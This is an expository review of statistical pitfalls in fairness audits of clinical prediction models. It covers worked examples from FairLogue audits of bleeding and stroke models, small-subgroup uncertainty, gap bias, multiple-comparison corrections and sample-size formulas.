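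### Auditing a model of bleeding on antidepressants

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a free toolkit that audits a model by race and gender together as well as separately. Souligne and Subbian first tried it on a model that predicts whether someone newly diagnosed with glaucoma will have surgery within six months. The cohort had 3,880 people and 726 surgeries. After the split into training and test data, the four test groups contained 130 Black men, 170 Black women, 238 white women and 247 white men.

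Sensitivity differed by 8 points between races, 17 points between genders and 33 points across the four groups, from 45% for white men to 78% for white women. Some of the wider gap across four groups is expected, because the highest and lowest of four groups usually lie further apart than two groups do. If the 130 Black men had surgery at the overall rate, they would have had about 24 surgeries, so correctly predicting one more surgery would raise their sensitivity by about 4 points.

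In April 2026 the same researchers published *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026), an audit of two more models, both built by other teams on All of Us data. They rebuilt each model on CDRv8 and then ran the toolkit on it.

One of these models predicts bleeding in people who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressant that can interfere with clotting. *Using machine learning to develop a clinical prediction model for SSRI-associated bleeding* (Goyal, Ng and colleagues, 2023) built the original from the 2021 release, starting with about 271,000 people who had both surveys and health records. To be included, patients needed a record that a pharmacy or clinic had dispensed or given them the drug, because a prescription alone does not prove that anyone took it. They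 also needed a recorded visit in the year before starting the drug and another afterwards. Only 10,362 people met these conditions, and 996 of them bled while taking the drug.

A developer's definition of the outcome can remove more events than years of recruitment add. CDRv8 has almost twice as many participants as the 2021 release, and Souligne and Subbian found 12,850 patients for their version, but they had only 667 bleeding events, a third fewer than Goyal and colleagues. Most of the drop is probably because they counted bleeding only within 90 days of exposure and included four drugs instead of seven.

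The next table shows the counts for each group from the release to the test set. The release counts come from Carrier and Navalta and the cohort counts from Souligne and Subbian, who did not publish events by race. The last two columns are therefore estimates, which assume that every group has the overall bleeding rate of 5.2% and that the test set is a fifth of the cohort.

| Group | In CDRv8 | In the bleeding cohort | Estimated events | Estimated events in a test set |
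|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 357,658 | 10,490 | 545 | 109 |
| Black | 99,788 | 2,177 | 113 | 23 |
| Asian | 22,400 | 183 | 10 | 2 |
| Hispanic, any race | 112,751 | 167 | 9 | 2 |

With two events in a group, sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Splitting by gender leaves even fewer events per group. If 27% of the Asian patients were men, as in the whole cohort, there would be about 49 Asian men, with two or three events among them. FairLogue can leave out groups below a minimum size, which was 20 people in the glaucoma example, but the minimum applies to people rather than events, so a group of 49 would be included despite having so few events.

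Hispanic people make up 18% of the release but 1.3% of this cohort. The drop is so large that the racial categories are a likely cause. White, Black and Asian patients add up to the full 12,850, so the cohort seems to exclude anyone without one of those three races on record. Borza and colleagues found that most Hispanic participants in All of Us have none of these races on record, so a filter on race would have removed them even if their health records were complete.

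Souligne and Subbian fitted a random forest and LightGBM, both of which combine many decision trees, for each drug and for all four together. The AUROC was 0.751 to 0.818 for the random forests and 0.556 to 0.798 for LightGBM. With both methods, groups differed little in the share of patients flagged or in the false positive rate. They differed much more in sensitivity, especially when split by race and gender together. One would expect sensitivity to be the least stable of these measures here, because it depends only on the 5% of patients who bled.

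FairLogue then compares the gaps with what chance would produce. It randomly shuffles the group labels among the patients and estimates the error rates again, repeating this many times (200 in the glaucoma example). The shuffled labels are unrelated to patients' health or care, so any gap between the shuffled groups is due to chance. The toolkit summarises the comparison in "u-values", which are near zero when the real gap is no bigger than the shuffled ones and rise as it exceeds them.

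The u-values were zero for false positives, but for missed events they averaged from 0.14 to 0.315, above the 0.10 that Souligne and Subbian had set as acceptable. The u-values for the largest gaps between groups were higher still in every drug cohort except sertraline. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and no group did consistently worse across the cohorts. Souligne and Subbian concluded that most of the gaps were comparable to what random labels would give. That seems right for false positives, but it is generous for missed events, where the average u-values exceeded their own threshold.

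A u-value near zero is weak evidence of fairness. In the original FairLogue paper, Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values drift towards zero when group membership is only weakly associated with the outcome, whatever the model does. When a group has only a few events, shuffling the labels also produces large gaps, so a real gap would have to be very large to stand out.

### Auditing a stroke model

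The other model in the April audit predicts stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation. Gao, Mar and colleagues designed it to be accurate across racial groups (*Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation*, 2024). They considered differences in AUROC between groups when tuning the model and gave each group its own cut-off for flagging patients.

The cohort has 11,160 people and 977 strokes. It is split by state instead of at random, with states that have a smaller share of Black patients used for development and those with a larger share used for testing.

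| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| States | Wisconsin, Minnesota, Arizona, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Texas | Florida, Michigan, Georgia, Illinois, Alabama |
| Starting dates | 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 |
| Patients | 8,777 | 2,383 |
| Black patients | 809 (9.2%) | 679 (28.5%) |
| Strokes within two years | 624 (7.1%) | 353 (14.8%) |

This split makes the audit far more informative about Black patients. A random fifth of the cohort would have included about 300 of them, with about 26 strokes at the overall stroke rate. The test set has 679, with about 100 strokes if they had strokes at the same rate as everyone else in it.

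However, the two sets differ in more than race. They come from different states, hospitals and years, and the stroke rate is twice as high in the test set. Sicker patients could explain some of that gap, as could differences in how hospitals record strokes or the effects of the pandemic. If the model did worse in the test set, an auditor could not easily tell which of these factors was responsible. The split also left only 809 Black patients for development, with perhaps 58 strokes among them.

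Souligne and Subbian reported an AUROC of 0.759 and the following gaps between groups:

| Measure | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 13.1 points | 1.5 points | 13.8 points |
| False positive rate | 10.1 points | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Sensitivity | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 9.4 points |

They describe these as results for the full cohort, so the figures may include patients from the development set, on whom a model usually performs better than on new patients. They also call the gaps minimal, but a 10-point difference in false positive rates between Black and white patients could matter a good deal to the people treated unnecessarily, because blood thinners, the usual way to prevent these strokes, can cause serious bleeding.

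The gaps in the share of patients flagged and in the false positive rate were almost entirely racial, and combining race with gender barely changed them. The sensitivity gap grew from at most 3.2 points to 9.4, but sensitivity is again the measure based on the fewest patients. If half of the Black patients in the test set were women, about 50 Black women had strokes, and five more correct predictions among them would raise the model's sensitivity for that group by 10 points.

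The comparison with random labels gave u-values close to zero on every measure. Estimated rates of missed strokes varied noticeably between groups, and several groups had higher rates and wider confidence intervals, but each group's estimate generally fell within the intervals of the others. Souligne and Subbian took this as a sign that race and gender themselves contributed very little to the gaps, and that other differences between patients, such as existing illnesses, were more likely causes. The audit could also have included too few strokes to detect a real difference.

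The cohort includes only Black and white patients, so no other group could be compared. None of the 22,400 Asian participants in CDRv8 or the 8,973 whose only recorded race was American Indian or Alaska Native were in either set.

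## How small groups produce unreliable fairness gaps

Audit software will calculate a sensitivity for any group with at least one event. A results table can therefore show a sensitivity based on two strokes next to one based on 500, both with the same number of decimal places. Chance affects the smaller group's estimate far more, and the gap between the groups is even less certain than that estimate.

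### Precision depends on events

People without the event do not affect a model's sensitivity. If a group has n events and the model's true sensitivity for that group is p, the standard error (roughly, how far the estimate typically falls from the truth) is

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The standard error of a group's sensitivity depends on the number of events in the group, not on the group's total size. With 10 events each, a group of 5,000 gives as imprecise an estimate as a group of 50. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so an auditor needs four times as many events to halve it.

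The textbook 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and it breaks down when events are few. If the model flags 9 of 10 events, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. If it flags all 10, the interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by including every true sensitivity that is reasonably compatible with the observed count:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

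Here p̂ is the observed sensitivity and z is 1.96.

| Events flagged | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

The two middle rows are group B and group A from the invented stroke model. Group B's interval includes group A's 60%.

The false positive rate is calculated from people without the event, who usually far outnumber those with it. Group B has 180 people without the event, so its false positive rate is much more precise than its sensitivity.

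The formula also assumes that events are independent. This assumption fails when one patient has several events. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, compares a hospital readmission model's sensitivity between two racial groups. The groups had 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients.

Many auditors use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from the group, with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much it varies. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) used this method on two models that identify patients who may need a conversation about end-of-life care, one developed at Stanford and the other by Epic, a company that makes health-record software.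 Some of the subgroup intervals ran above 100% or below 0%. The bootstrap can also make an estimate from a tiny group look certain. If a group has four events and the model flags all of them, every resample that contains an event gives a sensitivity of 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%.

### AUROC and calibration error

AUROC estimates are also unreliable when a group has few events. AUROC compares each person who had the event with each person who did not. A group with 10 events and 190 people without one has 1,900 such pairs, but they all reuse the same 10 people with events. By Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation, if the true AUROC is 0.75, the estimate from that group has a standard error of 0.091. With 10,000 people without the event instead of 190, the standard error would still be 0.090.

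*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* describes a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. The validation set had 22 patients under 16, two of whom did not respond. The model ranked these two as the most likely in the group not to respond, for an AUROC of 1.000, but both scored below the cut-off, for a sensitivity of zero. An auditor could cite the AUROC to argue that the model works perfectly for children, or the sensitivity to argue that it fails them completely. The paper contains no firm conclusion about fairness for such small subgroups.

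Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, used simulations to measure how chance affects fairness gaps. They studied models that predict student outcomes, such as dropping out of a course, but the same statistics apply to clinical models. They gave two groups identical true performance and recorded the gap an auditor would see. With a true AUROC of 0.6 and a group of 10 in which one person had the outcome, the middle 90% of AUROC gaps ran from −0.56 to 0.40. In another simulation with a group of 10, the middle 90% of gaps in false positive rate ran from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points. About seven people in that group did not have the outcome, so a single false alarm would raise the group's false positive rate by about 14 points.

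Common measures of calibration error tend to be higher in small groups, whereas AUROC has no systematic tendency to be higher or lower. The expected calibration error sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rate in each bin, and averages the differences. Suppose a bin contains 10 people who each have a true risk of 10%, and the model predicts exactly that. The observed rate will be 0%, 10%, 20% or more, and it differs from 10% by 7 points on average. With 1,000 people in the bin, the average difference is 0.8 points. Because the measure takes absolute values, chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel, so a perfectly calibrated model appears worse calibrated for the smaller group.

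Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, proposed an alternative that squares the differences, subtracts the amount expected from chance, and adapts the number of bins so that each holds at least 10 people. In their simulations, it had less of this bias than the standard measures, but it cannot remove the uncertainty. When they applied it to a model that predicts reoffending among young people in Catalonia, they found it nearly impossible to judge whether the model was fair, even after excluding groups with fewer than 100 people in the test data.

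The ratio of observed to predicted events can be calculated without bins, but its reliability also depends on the number of events. Group B's ratio was 1.16, which suggested that the model underestimated the group's risk. The usual approximation gives a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.76, so the model may instead have overestimated it.

### Why the highest-minus-lowest gap comes out too large

When an audit covers several groups, the gap between the highest and lowest observed values is larger on average than the true gap, even when each group's estimate is unbiased.

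Suppose group A truly has the highest sensitivity. The highest observed sensitivity in the audit must be at least as high as group A's observed sensitivity, because group A is one of the candidates. Over many repetitions of the audit, group A's observed sensitivity averages out to its true value, so the highest observed sensitivity must average at least that much. The same reasoning in reverse applies to the lowest. If Yₖ is the observed sensitivity of group k and μₖ the true one, then

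E[max Yₖ − min Yₖ] ≥ max μₖ − min μₖ

When a model performs equally well in every group, the true gap is zero, so the entire expected gap is excess caused by sampling error. If the groups' estimates are independent, roughly normal and have the same standard error, the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 1.13 standard errors for two groups, 2.06 for four and 2.85 for eight. With 10 events per group and a true sensitivity of 0.6, the standard error is 0.155, so the expected gap for four groups is 2.06 × 0.155 = 0.32. An exact calculation without the normal approximation gives 0.31.

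| Events in each group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 points | 32 points | 44 points |
| 50 | 8 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 5 points | 6 points |

*Expected gap in sensitivity when the true sensitivity is 60% in every group*

These figures allow a rough check on published gaps. If all four groups in the glaucoma audit had surgery at the same rate and the model's true sensitivity was 60% for each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points between them, around half of the 33 points observed. On similar assumptions, chance would produce a gap of about 9 points in the stroke audit, where the observed gap across race and gender was 9.4 points.

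An auditor can avoid the bias by choosing two groups in advance and always subtracting in the same order, so that chance errors can make the difference negative as well as positive. The estimate will still be imprecise, but it will not be biased towards showing unfairness.

### Correcting the gap

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways to summarise performance differences across many groups, including the highest-minus-lowest gap. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, all six overstated the differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age only because the data contain more languages than age bands.

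Their correction uses the variance of performance across groups, because its bias has an exact formula. With K groups, where σₖ is the standard error for group k,

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

The auditor estimates each σₖ² as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, subtracts their average from the observed variance, and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose four groups have 10 events each and observed sensitivities of 40%, 50%, 70% and 80%. The observed variance is 0.033 and the average sampling variance is 0.0215, which leaves 0.012. The correction lowers the estimated standard deviation between groups from 18 percentage points to 11.

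Putting an interval around the corrected figure takes a second step, because the observed rates already contain chance errors and each bootstrap resample adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each resample, using 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n² in place of Y(1 − Y)/n. They tested this on 100 simulated groups. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of simulations.

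| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When a model was perfectly fair, the uncorrected bootstrap never gave an interval that included zero. Lum and colleagues then tried both methods on a model that predicts income from 1994 US census data. Sensitivity appeared to differ significantly by race and by age without the correction, but both intervals included zero with it.

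The correction is weakest for tiny groups, where an auditor most needs it. If the model flags every event in such a group, Y(1 − Y) is zero, so the method treats the group's result as exact. The output is also a variance, which is harder to explain to a hospital than a gap in percentage points and does not show which group the model serves badly. Petersen and colleagues would skip the summary and report an interval for each group. That works for five groups and one model, but Lum and colleagues had in mind developers choosing between hundreds of models.

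Later work has focused on individual groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a conventional test for large groups and Bayesian intervals for small ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes the same framework and describes a "resolution limit", the group size below which no gap can reach statistical significance. For example, if a model's true sensitivity is 60%, it will miss all three events in a group 6.4% of the time by chance, so even missing all three would not be significant at the 5% level.

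*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that its confidence interval supports. A 15-point gap with an interval of 3 to 27 points counts as 3, and a gap whose interval includes zero is uncertified and counts as zero. In the paper's simulations, the method certified the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating uncertified groups as unresolved. This matters because its summary score counts them as zeros when averaging over all groups with a usable estimate. As groups shrink, this score therefore makes a model look fairer, while the highest-minus-lowest gap makes it look less fair.

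### Intersectional gaps

For sensitivity and the false positive rate, a gap between intersectional subgroups can never be smaller than the gap between the broader groups they make up, provided that both use the same data. Take women as an example, with sensitivity s and n events in total. If subgroup j, such as Black women, has nⱼ of those events and sensitivity sⱼ, then

s = Σ (nⱼ / n) sⱼ

The fractions add up to 1, so the sensitivity for women is a weighted average of the subgroups' sensitivities and lies between the lowest and highest of them. The same holds for every broad group, so the highest subgroup sensitivity is at least as high as that of any broad group, and the lowest is at least as low. The intersectional gap is therefore at least as wide as the gap between broad groups. The proof for the false positive rate is the same, with people who did not have the event in place of those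 who did.

The rule can fail if the auditor drops subgroups that are too small or people whose second characteristic is unknown. It does not apply to AUROC, because women's AUROC also includes pairs of one Black woman and one white woman, which neither subgroup's AUROC includes.

Souligne and Subbian reported larger disparities in the bleeding and stroke models across intersectional groups than by race or gender alone. A larger gap is not a finding in itself, because the largest gap between subgroups cannot be smaller than the largest gap between the groups they make up. Subdividing also widens the gap by chance, because it spreads the same events across more groups. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 60% for everyone, and the data contain 200 events. The expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates from chance alone is about 6 points with two equal groups, 14 with four and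 28 with eight.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients whose disparities had known causes. The largest intersectional gaps had the weakest statistical evidence. The results describe how the procedure behaves and do not measure disparities among real patients.

Intersectional analysis can still reveal unfairness that is not visible in broader groups. Suppose a model flags 50% of events among Black women and white men and 70% among Black men and white women, with equal numbers of events in each subgroup. Sensitivity is then 60% for Black patients, white patients, men and women alike, so comparing patients by race alone or sex alone shows no gap. To check whether such a pattern is real, an auditor can subtract the racial gap among men from the racial gap among women and put an interval around the result. The interval must account for the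 chance errors of all four subgroups. With 50 events in each and a sensitivity of about 60%, it would extend 27 points either side.

### Two ways to misread a small audit

An auditor can mistake a chance gap for bias, and correcting it may do harm. Lum and colleagues warn that adding fairness constraints to a model that was already fair will probably make it less accurate for everyone. Choi and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a small group's results are good by luck and the model can appear biased against the majority. A developer who corrects for this may create a real bias against the minority.

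The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant gap as proof of fairness. In the invented stroke model, the 15-point sensitivity gap has a 95% interval of about −8 to 36 points. This interval comes from Newcombe's method, which Choi and colleagues also use and which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. It includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes a gap of 36 points, which would be very serious. If the true gap were 15 points, an audit with these numbers of strokes would detect it only about 23% of the time.

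The same thing happened in most of Roy and colleagues' comparisons. Of the 15 characteristics they examined, which included insurance, income and housing as well as race, sex and age, 12 had too little data to detect a gap of the size observed. An 11-point gap by age was not significant for any disease, because the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 33 points. Across the 15 characteristics, the number of significant results correlated 0.56 with the size of the gap and 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest detectable gap. Significance therefore depended heavily on how much data each characteristic had.

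Even a very large dataset can contain subgroups too small for reliable estimates. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to look for patients on whom different models disagree. A subgroup defined by both age and heart disease had a high estimate, but the estimate was too uncertain to classify the subgroup as a priority. Only the broad group of heart patients had enough observations for a statistically distinguishable result.

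Comparing confidence intervals by eye adds another source of error, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. Lu and colleagues checked whether their subgroups' intervals overlapped, and Souligne and Subbian also relied partly on overlap. If both groups have the same standard error, the difference becomes significant at 2.8 times that error, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9 times. Auditors should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

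To claim that a model is fair, an auditor has to rule out gaps large enough to matter. Anterior, which automates insurers' decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance, sets a tolerance of 5 points either way and checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies inside it (*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, 2026). The intervals for sex, age, socioeconomic status and race all fell inside the tolerance. The interval for race was much wider, and the company attributed the test's limited power there to having fewer patients and did not present the result as evidence of parity. That seems overcautious, since an interval inside the tolerance is evidence against a larger gap. The comparison of white patients with everyone else is a more serious problem. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*,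 object to merged categories like this because they hide differences between the groups they combine.

Matos and colleagues suggest aiming for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of equal performance. This removes the bias in the highest-minus-lowest gap, because the auditor compares each group with a fixed standard, but each group still needs enough events for a precise estimate. If a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 50% and the model flags 6 of 10 events in a group, the hospital can't tell whether the model meets the standard there, because the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

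### Many comparisons at once

An audit that compares eight groups with everyone else, on four measures and at three cut-offs, makes 96 comparisons. If the model treats every group alike and the auditor uses the usual 5% significance level, about five comparisons will be significant by chance. An auditor who reports only the most striking result will report bias in a fair model. Trying several cut-offs can add many comparisons, because 33 of the 62 fairness measures that Matos and colleagues catalogued depend on one.

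The simplest way to limit false alarms from testing many groups is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each subgroup with all remaining patients. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, whether or not the groups overlap.

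The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and flags that group and all those before it. With 20 tests, the third-smallest p-value is compared with 0.0075. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies this procedure to subgroups, and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests it in simulations. Those simulations use groups that do not overlap, whereas an audit may cover both women and Black women.

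Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect. In the invented stroke model, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would cut the chance of detecting a true 15-point gap from 23% to about 4%. An auditor can limit this loss of power by choosing a few groups, one or two measures and a clinically sensible cut-off before seeing any results, and reporting everything else as exploratory.

Automated searches for badly served subgroups involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. *FairTree* (2026) compared several search methods on simulated data. One method, SliceLine, found real effects at its tuned setting but also raised far too many false alarms. A test based on shuffled labels had almost no power to find moderate effects, while the paper's preferred test detected considerably more of them.

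### How often audits report uncertainty

Matos and colleagues found that most of the 62 fairness measures in the 41 studies they reviewed had no confidence intervals. They listed this as a critical gap, along with the lack of sample-size requirements for evaluating fairness and the neglect of intersectional groups. The journal version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, covers 42 studies and 63 measures and identifies the same gap in quantifying uncertainty.

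Practice looks somewhat better among studies that report results by subgroup. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications up to August 2026. Of these, 83% gave subgroup sizes, 44% gave some measure of uncertainty with subgroup performance, and 22% included an intersectional analysis. The percentages for original studies could be higher, because the 87 include reviews and methodological papers that may have had no subgroup results of their own. But the review excluded studies that ignore subgroups, which makes the percentages higher than they would be across all studies. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* searched for high-impact papers on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found 45, none of which evaluated a fairness measure.

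No study appears to have recalculated a large set of published subgroup claims with uncertainty intervals. The nearest evidence in medicine concerns claims that one model beats another. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated the probability that such claims in medical imaging papers were false, and for most papers it exceeded 5%. Subgroup claims may well be false more often, since they use only part of each test set.

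*Same Model, Different People* tests this more directly, although it covers a handful of models and not the published literature. It reran audits under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and recorded whether each model still passed or failed a 5-point limit on its fairness gap. The sampling interval included the limit in 17 of 60 verdicts, so it was unclear from the data whether the model passed. Six of those 17 verdicts changed with the numerical settings, while none of the other 43 did.

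## How many people an audit needs, and methods for when there are fewer

An auditor can calculate in advance how many events each group needs for the audit to reliably detect a gap of a given size. For an outcome as rare as bleeding on antidepressants, that usually requires thousands of people per group. If a group is smaller than that, the auditor can recruit more of its members or rely on an assumption about the missing people.

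### Events needed to detect a gap

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is p₁ in one group and p₂ in another. An audit has 80% power if it would detect that gap in 80% of repetitions. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, this takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

events in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 events. At the bleeding cohort's event rate of 5.2%, that is about 5,600 people per group.

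| True sensitivities | Events needed per group | People needed per group at a 5.2% event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 21,000 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 5,600 |
| 80% and 65% | 135 | 2,600 |
| 80% and 60% | 78 | 1,500 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 690 |

The bleeding cohort had 183 Asian patients, of whom about 10 probably bled, too few to reliably detect even a 30-point gap. The table counts only held-out people, so if a developer holds out a fifth of the cohort, finding a 10-point gap would take about 28,000 Asian patients on these drugs. CDRv8 had only 22,400 Asian participants in total. The white test group, with an estimated 109 events, would also have fewer than the 290 needed.

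A larger comparison group reduces the number of events needed in the other group, but even with unlimited events for white patients, an auditor would need about 165 events in the other group to detect a 10-point gap. Testing many groups raises the requirement, from 290 events per group to about 550 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

In simulations by Roy and colleagues, 8,000 people per group gave 73% power to detect a 5-point gap in error rates. The median group in their benchmark had 308 held-out patients. Their smallest groups defined by both race and insurance had about three events, for which their formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 102 points, more than the maximum possible gap of 100.

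### The fairness-audit tutorial

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, put the calculation in a form that covers several measures and groups of unequal size:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ σ₁²/f + σ₂²/(1 − f) ] / (gap − tolerance)²

N is the total number of people, f is the fraction in group 1, and σ² is a variance that depends on the measure. For sensitivity, σ² is p(1 − p) divided by the group's event rate, so auditing sensitivity for a rare outcome takes many people. For the false positive rate, p(1 − p) is divided by the share of people without the event, so detecting a 10-point gap between rates of 15% and 25% would take only about 260 people per group in the bleeding example.

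The tolerance is the largest gap the auditor would accept. Setting it above zero greatly increases the number of events needed. If the true gap is 10 points and the auditor wants to show that it exceeds 5, each group needs about 1,160 events instead of 290. Singh and colleagues ask a one-sided question but use the two-sided cut-off of 1.96, so their event counts are slightly high. With a tolerance of zero, a one-sided cut-off would require about 230 events per group instead of 290.

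The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of people between two groups, known as Neyman allocation, which takes a fraction σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) from group 1. When both groups bleed at the same rate, this is close to an even split and saves only about 50 people out of 11,170. If bleeding were half as common in the second group, about 62% of the people should come from that group.

Singh and colleagues apply the calculation to each group, as a fairness audit requires. They assume that the auditor draws people at random from each group in the target population, records their true outcomes and can guess the model's performance in each group beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot study. All of Us doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. The tutorial doesn't cover AUROC or the calibration slope, and it leaves open how to share information between groups when an audit includes many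 intersectional ones.

### Precision targets and Riley's validation criteria

An auditor who wants to report each group's performance, and not test a gap, can choose how wide an interval to accept. For an interval of plus or minus w around a sensitivity of p, the group needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

events. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 around 0.80 takes about 246 events, or 4,700 people at a 5.2% event rate. The interval for the gap between two such groups would be wider, at about 7 points either side. Narrowing it to 5 points, for sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70, would take about 570 events in each group.

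The medical literature on prediction models mostly uses precision targets of this kind. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out four sample size calculations for validating a model in new patients. Each finds the number of people needed to estimate one measure with a chosen interval width. The measures are the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the AUROC and the net benefit, which weighs the gains from treating people correctly against the harms of treating others unnecessarily. The largest of the four results is the minimum sample size. The calibration slope is ideally 1. A lower slope means that predictions are too extreme, usually because the model overfitted, and a higher slope means that they are too moderate.

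Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted to hospital with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. Validating it requires 423 patients to estimate the observed-to-expected ratio, 347 for the AUROC and 949, with 408 events, for the calibration slope. The most common rule of thumb is 100 events and 100 non-events. When Riley and colleagues simulated validation studies of that size with a perfectly calibrated model, the observed risk at a given prediction still varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between studies. With 949 patients, it varied by 5 to 15 points in most regions.

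To use these criteria, one needs to know roughly how often the event occurs, how well the model will perform and how its predicted risks are spread. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) reviews the formulas and proposes a Bayesian alternative to using a single guess for each input.

Riley and colleagues calculate one sample size for the whole validation study, with no step for subgroups, but an auditor can apply the same formulas to each group. The next table shows the results for the Asian patients in the bleeding cohort, assuming a true AUROC of 0.75 and perfect calibration.

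| Measure | Target interval width | People needed | Events needed | Interval with 183 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.10 | 1,840 | 96 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| Observed ÷ expected events | 0.22 | 5,800 | 302 | 0.54 to 1.86 |

The two widths come from the covid-19 example. An auditor might accept a wider interval for the second measure, because an 11% error in a 5% risk is about half a percentage point. But with an interval from 0.54 to 1.86, the auditor cannot tell whether the model predicts about half the group's actual risk or nearly double it.

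Riley and colleagues found that the sample size needed to estimate the calibration slope rises when patients' predicted risks are closer together. A group whose members mostly have similar risks therefore needs more people than the calculation for the whole population suggests, even if its event rate is the same.

### Sample sizes for building a fair model

A model can also be unreliable for a group because the development data included too few people from that group. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that developers should report how uncertain a model's risk estimates are as part of fairness checks, because the uncertainty is larger for people with rare combinations of characteristics.

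The older criteria for development do not address this. They ask for enough people to estimate the overall risk precisely and to keep overfitting small across the whole population. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, added a calculation for individual predictions. The developer chooses a core set of predictors, specifies how they are distributed in the population, and writes down an assumed model that links them to risk. From these, software calculates the Fisher information that one average person contributes, which is a matrix I describing how much a single record reveals about the model's coefficients. For a person with predictor values x and a development sample of n people,

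variance of the predicted log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

The sample size n appears only as the divisor, so the developer can quickly see how doubling it would change anyone's interval. The rest of the expression is large for people with unusual values of x.

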